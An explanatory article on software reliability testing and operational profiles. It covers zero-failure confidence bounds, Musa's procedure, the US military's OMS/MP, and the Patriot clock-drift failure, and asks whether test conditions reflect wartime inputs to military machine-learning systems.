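# Operational profiles and whether test conditions represent wartime inputs to military machine learning

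## What a failure rate measured in testing tells us

Reliability testing estimates how often a system will fail in use from how often it fails in tests. The estimate is only as good as the match between test conditions and conditions of use. Engineers therefore try to draw their tests from an operational profile, a probability distribution over the situations the system will encounter in use. For payment software, last year's transactions supply a fair profile. A profile is harder to build for a weapon sight or a reconnaissance drone, because the use that matters most is a future war against an enemy who will try to make the system fail. This problem has grown as armed forces put machine learning into these systems, since nobody can work out from a written design how such software will behave on a new input.

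### Learned components, demands and failures

In conventional software a programmer writes the procedure, whereas in machine learning, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a model arrives at a procedure by going through many examples and being corrected whenever its output is wrong. For image recognition, each example usually has a label giving the right answer, such as "truck" or "person". The finished model may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, few of which have a meaning that an engineer could check individually. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour developers fitted to data in this way, unlike the camera, the radio and the ordinary code around it.

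According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output. Testers can only try a sample of inputs and infer from it how the component will behave on the rest.

A vehicle detector, for example, takes an image and returns rectangles, each with a class such as "vehicle" and a score. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos, which the researchers' partners had recorded at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The footage included T-72 tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers, some of them in snow or half hidden by trees. The detectors had learned mostly from civilian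 photographs, which hurt their performance. The best reached an average precision of 29.3%. Average precision summarizes missed objects and false alarms in one score, which cannot be converted into a failure rate.

To measure a failure rate, a tester must first define one trial, or demand, which is an occasion on which the component must produce an output. In a nuclear reactor's protection system, where much of this theory developed, a demand is a set of sensor readings that requires a safe shutdown. For a detector, the natural demand is one image, but a tester could also count each person or vehicle as a demand. The French and Norwegian footage contains 3,316 images and 10,683 people and vehicles. A false alarm over an empty field is a failure if each image is a demand, but it isn't counted if each person or vehicle is a demand.

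A failure is an output that does not meet the requirement, and for images the requirement takes some work to define. The usual scoring rule compares the detector's rectangle with one that a human annotator drew, and divides the area the two share by the area they cover together. If the ratio falls below a threshold, often one half, the detection does not count. Liezenga and colleagues found cases where the annotator's rectangle included the barrel of a tank's gun and the detector's did not, which lowered the ratio. They doubted that an operator who wants to know whether a tank is there would care. Testers must also choose, before the test, the score above which a detection counts. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing this cut-off afterwards can make a component look more reliable than it would if the cut-off had been fixed beforehand.

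The failure probability per demand is the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated distribution. It may seem odd to speak of chance, since most detectors return the same rectangles if they process the same image twice. Software engineers once had this argument, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall: some held that software fails systematically and that a probability of failure was therefore meaningless. The view that prevailed is that the uncertainty lies in which inputs cause failure and when those inputs will turn up. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the quantity as a sum, here in simpler notation:

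p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

The failure probability p is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all possible demands x, where P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. p therefore depends on both the component and the distribution of demands.

### A test with no failures

A finite test can give a confidence bound on p, but not p's exact value. The bound is an upper limit computed by a method that errs at no more than a stated rate, and it is easiest to calculate when the component passes every test.

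Suppose a tester draws N demands independently, and the component fails on each with probability q. It passes one demand with probability 1 − q, and all N with probability (1 − q)^N. If q is large, a clean run of any length would be a remarkable piece of luck. So the tester decides in advance how much luck to allow, a small number α such as 0.05 or 0.01, and looks for the q at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to exactly that:

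(1 − q)^N = α, which gives q = 1 − α^(1/N)

Any failure probability larger than q would make a run of N tests without failure even less likely, so the tester rules it out. This makes q the upper bound at confidence level 1 − α. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) also gives the approximation ln(1/α)/N, which is slightly higher than the exact bound and so errs on the safe side. It is about 3/N at 95% confidence and 4.6/N at 99%.

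Rearranging the formula gives the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim: N = ln α / ln(1 − q). A claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence needs 4.605 / 0.0010005, or 4,603 failure-free demands after rounding up. At 95% confidence, it needs 2,995.

| Claimed failure probability, at most | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
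| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, but raising the confidence in a claim takes relatively few more. For the 1-in-1,000 claim, *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a study for Finland's nuclear regulator, gives figures of about 6,900 demands for 99.9% confidence and about 9,200 for 99.99%.

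The standard real example is the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The system originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported that claim. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Engineers later tested the final software on 5,000 simulated demands, which was enough to support the relaxed requirement with 99% confidence, whereas the original requirement would have needed 46,050.

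The test also rejects many components that meet the requirement. A component with a true failure probability of 1 in 2,000, half the 1 in 1,000 allowed, has only about a one in ten chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a failure. A tester can allow for some failures by the same reasoning, by finding the failure probability q at which so few failures would be just barely plausible. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that one failure in 6,636 demands supports the same 99% claim as none in 4,603. Image detectors fail much more often. If one failed on 100 images out of 1,000, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be a little under 12 in 100.

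### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. If many test teams each drew fresh demands and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of their bounds would, in the long run, lie above the true failure probability. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying below the bound one team happened to get. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* lists that interpretation as an error.

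To say how probable a claim is after a test, one needs some view of how good the component was likely to be before it. Suppose 10,000 detectors all fail on 1 demand in 500, twice the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000. Each has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through 4,603 test demands without a failure, so about one of them will pass. That detector will have a 99% confidence bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate, and the bound will be false.

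Bayesian statistics expresses that view as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. If the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then 4,602 demands without a failure do give a 99% probability that p is below 1 in 1,000. The other method requires just one more demand, and this near agreement probably explains why even specialists confuse the two readings. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the requirement holds, which is right only with a prior like this. A buyer with reason to expect components slightly worse than the requirement would get a lower probability from the same test.

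A component with a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 demands can still fail within its next 1,000. If its failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 demands without a failure. If all failure rates are assumed equally likely before testing, a component that has just passed 4,602 demands without a failure has only about a 50% chance of passing another 4,602.

### What the bound takes for granted

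IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, attaches conditions to this calculation. Apart from the formal ones (more than 100 tests, no failures), they come down to these, with the last added from the wider literature:

- The tester drew the demands as they arise in use. For a reactor this means listing the events that could trigger a shutdown, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and working out how often each occurs and what the sensors would then show.
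- The tests are independent of one another. A reactor protection system resets after each shutdown, so this is plausible there. Frames of one video are another matter. If a detector handled all 3,316 frames in the French and Norwegian footage without fault, the formula would give a 95% bound of about 0.09%. If the frames in each video always pass or fail together, there are really only 80 tests, and the bound is 3.7%.
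- The tester recognises every failure. A simulated reactor emergency should end in a shutdown, and anyone can see whether it did. For images the check is a human label, and if the annotator and the detector both overlook a vehicle under the trees, the image counts as a pass.
- The component in use is the one that went through the test, unchanged.

The last condition matters whenever a test finds a fault. Once developers have repaired the software, nobody knows for certain whether they have made it better or worse, so a common rule discards the earlier passes and restarts the count. Littlewood and Wright showed that this rule can be too lenient, because it ignores the evidence from the failure itself, and because a system that keeps retaking the same test will eventually pass whether or not anyone fixes anything. Under their alternative, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired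 version must pass 5,635 further demands, rather than the 4,602 required by the common rule. Their method still gives some credit for passes before the repair and ignores the chance that the repair introduces a new fault. This is generous to a learned component, because the usual repair is further training, which can change any of its millions of parameters.

Better test practice can do much to meet three of these conditions, through more separate videos, more careful labels and a frozen version of the software. But testers can draw demands as they arise in use only if they know what that use is. Running more tests does not help, because, as Zhao notes, more observations reduce sampling error but do not make an unrepresentative profile any more representative.

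Military systems face demands in several settings. In developmental testing, engineers measure components and prototypes while they can still change the design, often on stored images. *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of the US Code that governs the military, defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) adds that the system must be representative of the one that troops will receive, with trained operators. In war, the demands depend on the enemy, the terrain and the weather, and no tester chooses them. An unchanged detector can have a different failure probability in each setting, and each figure can be correct. A bound on the failure probability holds for demands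 drawn as they are in use, so anyone who quotes one for a military system has to say which use they mean.

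## The operational profile in software reliability engineering

Software does not wear out, so an input that made a program fail last year will make it fail again today unless somebody changes the program. In the formula p = Σ P(x) · F(x), F is therefore the same for every user, while P differs from one user to the next.

Suppose a program converts map coordinates, and a sign error makes it fail for every place south of the equator. Two firms run identical copies, and between them they use it for only four cities.

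| City requested | Does the program fail? (F) | Share of firm A's requests | Share of firm B's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Nairobi | 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Lima | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The sign error makes the software fail with probability 0.01 per request at firm A and 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 at firm B, although both firms run the same code. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, which Strigini and Littlewood (1997) wrote for the European Space Agency, defines the "size" of a fault as the probability that it makes the software fail on a demand drawn from the operational profile, so the same error is larger at firm B. According to Strigini and Littlewood, operating systems show this effect in practice because different people use them so differently.

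### Musa's procedure

John Musa, who managed software projects at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, did the most to turn this idea into a routine. He traced the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) recalled that the concept was meant to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use.

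Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined the operational profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, which is P in the formula. But a real program has too many possible inputs to list. In Musa's later work, the profile became a list of operations with their probabilities. An operation is a major task, such as forwarding a phone call, that the system completes before it starts another. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to draw up such a profile and proposed that managers also use it to divide up development work.

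Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial based on Musa's courses, break the job into five steps:

1. Identify whoever or whatever can start an operation. The analyst begins with types of customer (organisations that buy the product for similar purposes) and works down to types of user within them. Other computer systems count too, as does the product itself if it starts tasks on its own.
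2. List the operations that each of these can start, using the requirements, user manuals, prototypes and earlier versions.
3. Have experts check the list for gaps. It usually runs from 20 operations to several hundred.
4. Estimate how often each operation occurs, from system logs, records of a similar product, business forecasts or, failing those, judgement.
5. Divide each operation's rate by the total rate, which gives its probability.

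Musa's standard illustration is Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T service. Subscribers tell it where they will be at different times of day, and it forwards their voice and fax calls there. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives this profile for it:

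| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters forwarding numbers | 0.10 |
| Check a section of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
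| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Testers then allot their test cases in the same proportions, so fax calls get 15% of them. Strict proportion works poorly for the operation in the bottom row, recovery from a hardware failure. A test of 500 cases drawn at random from this profile has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it, yet a telephone company would care a great deal if recovery didn't work. Musa therefore adjusted the allotment for critical operations. The adjustment is sensible, but it means that the raw share of failed tests no longer estimates the failure rate in use.

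Strigini and Littlewood cite Musa's estimate that drawing up an operational profile takes only about two person-months for a project with ten developers lasting 18 months. They also report his results from Definity, a telephone system whose customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release. AT&T had introduced other quality measures at the same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the profile alone. The profile may have helped partly because use and failures were so concentrated, with 20% of the operations accounting for 90% of use and 20% of the faults causing 95% of the failures.

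An operational profile relies on a good idea of how people will use the product. A telephone company has call records, but the US military works from a written forecast called the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

One reason to test in proportion to use is that it makes better use of the time available for fixing faults. Musa and Williams give the example of a system with two operations, A and B, which make up 90% and 10% of use. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to find and fix ten faults. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the average weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, one fault remains in A and nine in B, and the weighted average falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

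This example shows the benefit of concentrating tests on the operations people use most, but it does not show that testing time should be divided in proportion to use. On the same assumptions, spending all ten hours on A would be better still, lowering the figure to 1.0 while leaving B untested. The example leaves out the diminishing returns of real testing, which would shift the best split back towards some time on B, though not necessarily exactly one hour.

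The better argument for testing in proportion to use is that it measures reliability, so the confidence bounds of the previous section apply. Deliberately testing extreme values, odd combinations and overloads may turn up many faults quickly, but the number found does not show how often a user will run into one.

E. N. Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence on this in 1984, from nine of the company's large software products. About a third of the faults in his data would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that shows up every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team that judged its progress by the number of faults removed would think the first effort a hundred times more productive.

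*Research Report: Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* notes that errors individually unlikely to cause trouble can, and often do, add up to a significant failure rate. A thousand faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use will together cause as many failures as one fault that does so every five years. The number of copies in service also matters, because 5,000 copies running all year will trigger each of those rarer faults about once a year. Adams's figures are a reason to weight faults by how often they cause failures, which depends on the operational profile.

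Strigini and Littlewood argue that drawing tests at random finds faults with probabilities proportional to their size, which no other kind of testing does, so the faults that matter most to users tend to come up first. They were replying to the long-standing criticism that random tests find faults poorly compared with an expert who knows where software tends to break. They do not conclude that random testing is always the more efficient way to improve a program, and they wanted more evidence on that. Most projects need both random and expert-chosen tests, but people sometimes misread the results of one as if they came from the other. A collection of photographs that fool a vehicle detector can be very useful to its developers, but the detector's failure rate on that collection does not indicate its failure rate in service.

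Testers can get both from a single campaign if they keep track of how far they have departed from the profile. Musa and Ackerman describe "testing compression", in which testers cut repetitive cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new. In their example the compression factor is two, so they expect the failure rate in operation to be half the rate measured in the test. The correction is only as accurate as the factor, and using a single factor means assuming that the test raises the rate of every kind of failure by the same proportion.

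### When the profile is a guess

Musa argued in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that usage data for operational profiles exist more often than programmers think, because the business side of a company holds them. A company rarely approves a new product without a business case, which has to include estimates of how much customers will use each function. Musa was answering the usual complaint that somebody has to make up the numbers in a profile, and he added that a profile with errors is far better than none.

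Even a rough profile helps testers decide where to spend test time, since it will identify the busiest operations. It is less reliable for estimating a failure probability. Strigini and Littlewood warn that errors in the profile can, in theory, make the estimate take any value between 0 and 1. For example, if testers ask the coordinate program only about Oslo and Madrid, they will measure a failure rate of 0, but a customer who asks only about Lima will see a failure rate of 1.

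How much a given error matters depends on how unevenly the failures are spread. Suppose the testers of Fone Follower get the share of fax calls wrong but have the right mix among the other operations. Then:

error in p = error in the fax share × (failure rate of fax calls − failure rate of everything else)

An operational profile can be quite inaccurate without doing much harm, provided that the software works about equally well everywhere. If fax calls make up 15% of use and fail 2 times in 1,000, while everything else fails once in 1,000, the overall failure rate is 1.15 in 1,000. Testers who guessed a fax share of 30% would get 1.30 in 1,000, which is only 13% too high. But if fax calls fail 1 time in 10, the true overall rate is about 16 in 1,000, and the same wrong guess gives about 31 in 1,000, nearly double. Nobody knows whether the software works equally well everywhere until they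 have tested each part, including the parts that the profile treats as rare.

Researchers have tested how sensitive reliability estimates are to errors in the operational profile. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, generated random graphs to stand in for programs, put errors into the profile and compared the estimates from four statistical models. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a software system whose faults they already knew, so they could check the estimates. Such experiments depend on knowledge that the testers of a new product do not have. In 1997, Strigini and Littlewood wrote that some authors expected the errors likely in practice to have little effect, but that testers did not yet have enough experience to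 know in advance which approximations were safe.

They also point out that the same error in the profile does more harm to a more ambitious claim. An error that shifts the failure probability by 1 in 100,000 hardly matters to a claim of 1 in 1,000, but it invalidates a claim of 1 in a million, however many tests support it.

An accurate profile can go out of date, because adding a feature changes how often people use the old ones and users find uses for a system that its designers never thought of. A profile of the "average" user may also describe no actual user. For example, if firms A and B send equal numbers of requests, their average failure probability is 35.5%, but neither firm has that failure probability.

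### What a list of operations leaves out

Musa's profile gives the probability of each operation, but the formula requires the probability of each input. In Musa's procedure, once the testers know how many test cases a fax call gets, they divide its possible inputs into classes that the software processes differently, such as calls forwarded within the local area. They then choose among the classes with equal probability, which assumes that the classes are equally likely in use.

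Suppose fax calls are either local or long-distance, and the software fails on 1 in 100 long-distance calls but never on local ones. If testers run equal numbers of each, they will measure a failure rate of 1 in 200 for fax calls. If 95% of real fax calls are local, the true rate is 1 in 2,000, so the measured rate is ten times too high even though the testers have the right share for every operation in the table. This error is on the safe side, but if the fault were in local calls instead, the true rate would be almost twice the measured one.

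For reasons like this, researchers proposed extending the definition in 2004, arguing that operations alone do not adequately represent how people use most industrial software. Juhlin, working at AT&T, had already partly addressed the problem in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (1992) by splitting the profile into a usage profile and a configuration profile, which reduced the wide variation among customers to a manageable set of test environments. Musa's procedure also called for separate tests of major variations of a product, such as a version of Fone Follower for the Japanese telephone network.

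The theory underlying operational profiles has always included the software's environment. Strigini and Littlewood want testers to define an input broadly enough that the same input always gives the same result, which means including the state of the computer's memory, the load on the computer and anything outside it that affects the outcome. For software that runs continuously, a single input may have to be a whole history. If a control program reads two sensors 100 times in a row, its input for testing purposes is 200 numbers, and the profile has to specify which sequences are likely. A usage model can do this by giving the probability of each possible next step from the system's current state. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), a volume on US military procurement, describes such models, though few people used them at the time.

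The objection is much stronger for a vehicle detector than for a telephone service. The detector's list of operations might have a single entry, "process one image", with a probability of 1. This profile is complete by Musa's definition but useless to a tester, because everything that determines whether the detector works, such as lighting, camera angle and vehicle type, varies within that one operation.

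### Reusing a component

Engineers often build systems from parts that already have a good record elsewhere. A supplier may offer a software module that has run for years with a known failure rate, and the buyer may want to use that rate for the new system. Strigini and Littlewood allow this only if the module's operational profile is the same in the new system as in the earlier ones. Strictly speaking, a component has a failure probability only for a given profile, and the formula for p gives that probability for any profile.

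A supplier could make this practical by publishing a failure rate for each class of demand, which each buyer could weight by that class's share of its own demands. For the coordinate program, the rates would be 0 for the northern hemisphere and 1 for the southern, so a firm's failure probability would be the share of its requests that lie south of the equator.

This is harder inside a larger system because one component often determines the profile of the next. Suppose a detector finds possible vehicles in an image and passes each one to a second component, which names the type. The second component gets the type wrong in 2% of sharp pictures and 20% of blurred ones. With the original detector, 5% of the pictures it receives are blurred, so its failure probability is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 2.9%. The developers then install a more sensitive detector that picks up more distant vehicles,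 which raises the share of blurred pictures to 30%. The second component's failure probability rises to 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 7.4%, although the component itself has not changed.

The calculation also assumes that "blurred" means the same thing before and after the change. If the original detector passed on pictures blurred by movement and the new one passes on pictures blurred by distance, the 20% failure rate may no longer hold, because the rate for a class of demands depends on the mix of demands within it.

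## The military's written profile: the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile

The Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile (OMS/MP) is the US military's written forecast of how troops will use a new piece of equipment. Its mission profiles each describe one kind of mission from start to finish: what the system does, for how long or how far, in what surroundings, and what would make the mission fail. Its operational mode summary combines these missions, giving the relative frequency of each and the share of the system's hours, miles or rounds fired that falls in each mode of operation and each environment.

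When the summary combines missions, it should account for their length as well as their frequency. Suppose that out of every 100 missions, a truck hauls supplies on 70, driving 60 miles on each, half on paved roads. On the other 30 it recovers broken-down vehicles, driving 20 miles on each, a tenth on paved roads. The truck covers 4,800 miles in all, 2,160 of them paved, so the summary should give paved roads 45%. Averaging the two kinds of mission by frequency alone would give 38%.

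In the US Army, the OMS/MP has traditionally been written by combat developers, staff who speak for the future users and often come from the branch that will operate the system, such as the artillery. The programme's managers pass the document to the companies competing for the contract, whose engineers use it to design the system. According to the U.S. Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008), testers should obtain the OMS/MP before a reliability test and ask its originator about anything unclear. Only a test with enough operating time, under conditions similar to those in the OMS/MP, can produce valid reliability data.

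### One vehicle's roads and terrain

The military's purchase specifications show what such a profile looks like. One for a semitrailer sets out 6,000 miles of testing with a 6-ton payload:

| Road or terrain | Miles | Share of distance | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved road | 2,400 | 40% | 45–55 |
| Gravel and dirt road | 1,620 | 27% | 20–30 |
| Level cross-country | 1,500 | 25% | 20–30 |
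| Hilly cross-country | 360 | 6% | 20–30 |
| Belgian block (rough stone paving) | 120 | 2% | 15–20 |

These shares are of distance, and shares of time would be quite different. At the top speeds allowed, the whole course takes about 166 hours, and the trailer spends only 44 of them, or 26%, on paved road. A tyre that wears with distance and an electronic box that ages with time therefore have different operational profiles on the same trailer. Anyone who uses percentages from an OMS/MP has to check whether they refer to distance, time or another unit.

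The specification also defines a failure as a fault from a short list that the crew cannot correct within an hour using the standard equipment carried on the tractor or trailer. Faults caused by people or maintenance do not count.

Some profiles describe the work in more detail. The specification for the M520 Goer, an 8-ton cargo truck, assumed a life of 250 missions, each covering 100 miles in five hours. The truck would carry 8 tons for half of the time, carry 4 tons for a quarter of it, and run empty for the rest. Once every ten missions, its winch would attempt an overload and then recover a load at 90% of capacity.

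This level of detail suits a truck, whose failures depend mostly on load, speed and ground, but not an image recogniser.

### From the profile to a test schedule

The mission length in the profile leads directly to a reliability requirement. The worked example in DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without failure. If the gun is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running, the chance of completing a mission of t hours is

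R = e^(−t/θ)

where θ is the mean time between failures. Setting R to 0.75 and t to 18 gives a θ of about 62.5 hours, which becomes the requirement that testers check. The requirement is therefore tied to the mission length. If the army fights in a way that keeps the guns in action for 36 hours at a time, a howitzer that exactly meets its requirement will complete only 56% of its missions.

The test length follows from the same formula, using the same reasoning as the confidence bound for demands but with hours in place of demands. To show a θ of at least 62.5 hours with 90% confidence, testers must run the gun for 2.3 times 62.5, or 144 hours, without a failure. The Army's procedure uses the same factor of 2.3, and if the gun fails once, testers extend the test to 4.0 times the requirement, here 250 hours.

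Testers then divide the hours among the environments. When the OMS/MP gives several environments by percentage, the Army's procedure requires them to match each percentage. If the howitzer's profile puts 10% of its hours in deep mud, the test includes about 14 hours of mud, and a defect that stops the gun once every 20 hours in mud has roughly an even chance of going unnoticed. The overall bound of 62.5 hours would still be sound for the profile as written, since mud makes up so little of it, but it would not apply to a battery that spent a whole spring in mud.

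Short tests also reject good equipment. DOT&E's guidance compares test plans that hold the chance of accepting a bad system to 10%, and its mileages imply a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures:

| Failures allowed | Miles, standard test | Chance of rejecting a good system | Miles, Bayesian test with 5% chance of rejecting a good system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,780 | 58% | 2,940 |
| 3 | 13,362 | 43% | 5,680 |
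| 5 | 18,550 | 32% | 8,580 |

The Bayesian plans are shorter because they give credit for earlier data, such as the results of developmental tests. The guidance warns testers not to simply pool and average all the data. They have to account for the conditions of each test and score failures by the same rules throughout. The scoring rule is easy to break because Army developmental testers normally count only hardware and software failures against the requirement, and exclude failures caused by crew error, poor manuals or missing spare parts, which also stop vehicles in combat.

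The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), a successor to the Humvee, was required to average 2,400 miles between operational mission failures. DOT&E reported that in November 2014 Army and Marine units tested the competing designs at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in 96-hour scenarios at the tempo given in the OMS/MP. According to Defense Daily's *Oshkosh JLTV Five Times More Reliable Than Lockheed*, the armoured Humvees included for comparison averaged 2,986 miles between such failures. A JLTV could thus have met its requirement and still broken down more often than the vehicle it was replacing. Oshkosh's design, which went into production, did better than the Humvee, and the other two did worse.

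Production vehicles later covered 36,000 test miles, 15 times the 2,400-mile requirement, and DOT&E reported that an improved model exceeded the requirement. By the same reasoning as for the howitzer, the vehicles could have failed up to nine times and still shown 2,400 miles with 90% confidence, for the mix of ground the test drivers covered.

DOT&E can limit its verdict on a system to the uses in the written profile. After soldiers tested an Army cargo truck, the FMTV A2, DOT&E called it effective on its main local haul missions "in accordance with its expected operating scenarios and profiles". The unit completed 87% of its missions, and the truck contributed to none of the failed ones. A commander who wants to use the truck for something else can't rely on that verdict.

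### Design reference missions and the legal standard

Engineers also work from a design reference mission, which is easy to confuse with an OMS/MP. It describes a specific mission in enough detail to guide the design, including the enemy's weapons, the terrain, the weather and the order of events. Designers usually choose the mission because it is demanding. For a ship's radar, the mission might be to detect four missiles arriving together, low over the water, in heavy rain. The OMS/MP for the same radar would show that the radar spends most of its hours searching when there is nothing to detect.

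If the radar passes the reference mission nine times out of ten, that is good evidence of how it handles a hard case, but like any test on hand-picked cases, it doesn't give a failure rate in service. The OMS/MP, by contrast, weights everything by frequency, so a rare attack that would sink the ship may get only a few minutes of a long test.

Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Section 139 of Title 10 requires operational testing to take place under "realistic combat conditions". Under section 4171, a major weapon programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed this testing, and computer modelling or simulation alone does not qualify.

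Neither section defines "realistic" in terms of how often each condition should occur. A failure rate that holds in combat has to come from realistic trials in the right proportions, and the statute guarantees at most the realism. A test can have a thinking opponent, jamming, smoke and tired soldiers, and still contain far more night fighting than the next war will. A driver on a proving ground can also cover exactly 40% of the distance on paved road and 2% on Belgian block without meeting an enemy. The units at Fort Stewart matched the OMS/MP's tempo, which is a step towards the right proportions, but the terrain was still that of coastal Georgia.

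### When war overtook the profile

The Patriot air defence system failed in 1991 because the Army used it in a way nobody had planned for. Its designers meant it to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move often, operating for only a few hours at each site to avoid detection. In the Gulf War it stayed in one place, defending bases and cities against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which fly more than twice as fast as its original targets. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire at the missile.

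Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explained the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The system's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started up, and multiplied by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, so the computer cut it off after 24 bits and lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every count. After detecting a missile, the radar used the time and the missile's speed to work out where to look next. If it looked in the wrong place and saw nothing, the system dropped the target as a false alarm. GAO calculated how the error grew:

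| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Error in where the radar looked for a Scud (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours without a restart, a Scud would be outside the area the radar searched. Restarting the computer reset the error to zero, so a battery that moved every few hours would never have noticed it.

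More testing on the original profile would not have helped. If 100 test runs of eight hours each had all succeeded, the formula used for the howitzer would have given a mean time between failures of at least 347 hours with 90% confidence, which implies at least a 75% chance of getting through a 100-hour run. The true chance of still being able to track a Scud after 100 hours was zero. The formula assumes that a system is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its hundredth, but the Patriot's error built up with time. If the profile had included 100-hour runs, a single test of that length against a simulated Scud would have exposed the problem.

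On 11 February Israel sent the Army data showing that the radar's search area shifted noticeably after eight hours. Army officials assumed that their own units did not run the system for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later sent a message that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

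The evidence on ground vehicles in Iraq is less clear. The Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, described in *Iraq* how Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles were running at five or six times their normal rates and trucks at up to ten times. It also cited an Army analysis which concluded that a year in Iraq put as much wear on equipment as five years of peacetime use. Sparrow, Chappell and colleagues (2007), in *Ground Vehicle Fleet Health*, drew on the Army's own cost and maintenance records and described the use of its vehicles as "increased, but still modest". The two sources may cover different sets of vehicles, since average use will be lower for a fleet that includes vehicles parked in Germany and Texas than for the vehicles in Iraq alone.

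Heavier use is a different problem from a wrong profile. A truck that drives five times as far breaks down five times as often per month, but its failures per mile need not change, so a requirement in miles between failures can still hold. But a change in the mix of terrain invalidates the requirement. Suppose the semitrailer fails once in 10,000 miles on paved road, once in 5,000 on gravel, and once in 1,000 on everything rougher. On its test profile it averages about 2,360 miles between failures. It would average about 1,330 in a theatre where 10% of the driving is on paved road, 20% on gravel and 70% on rougher ground.

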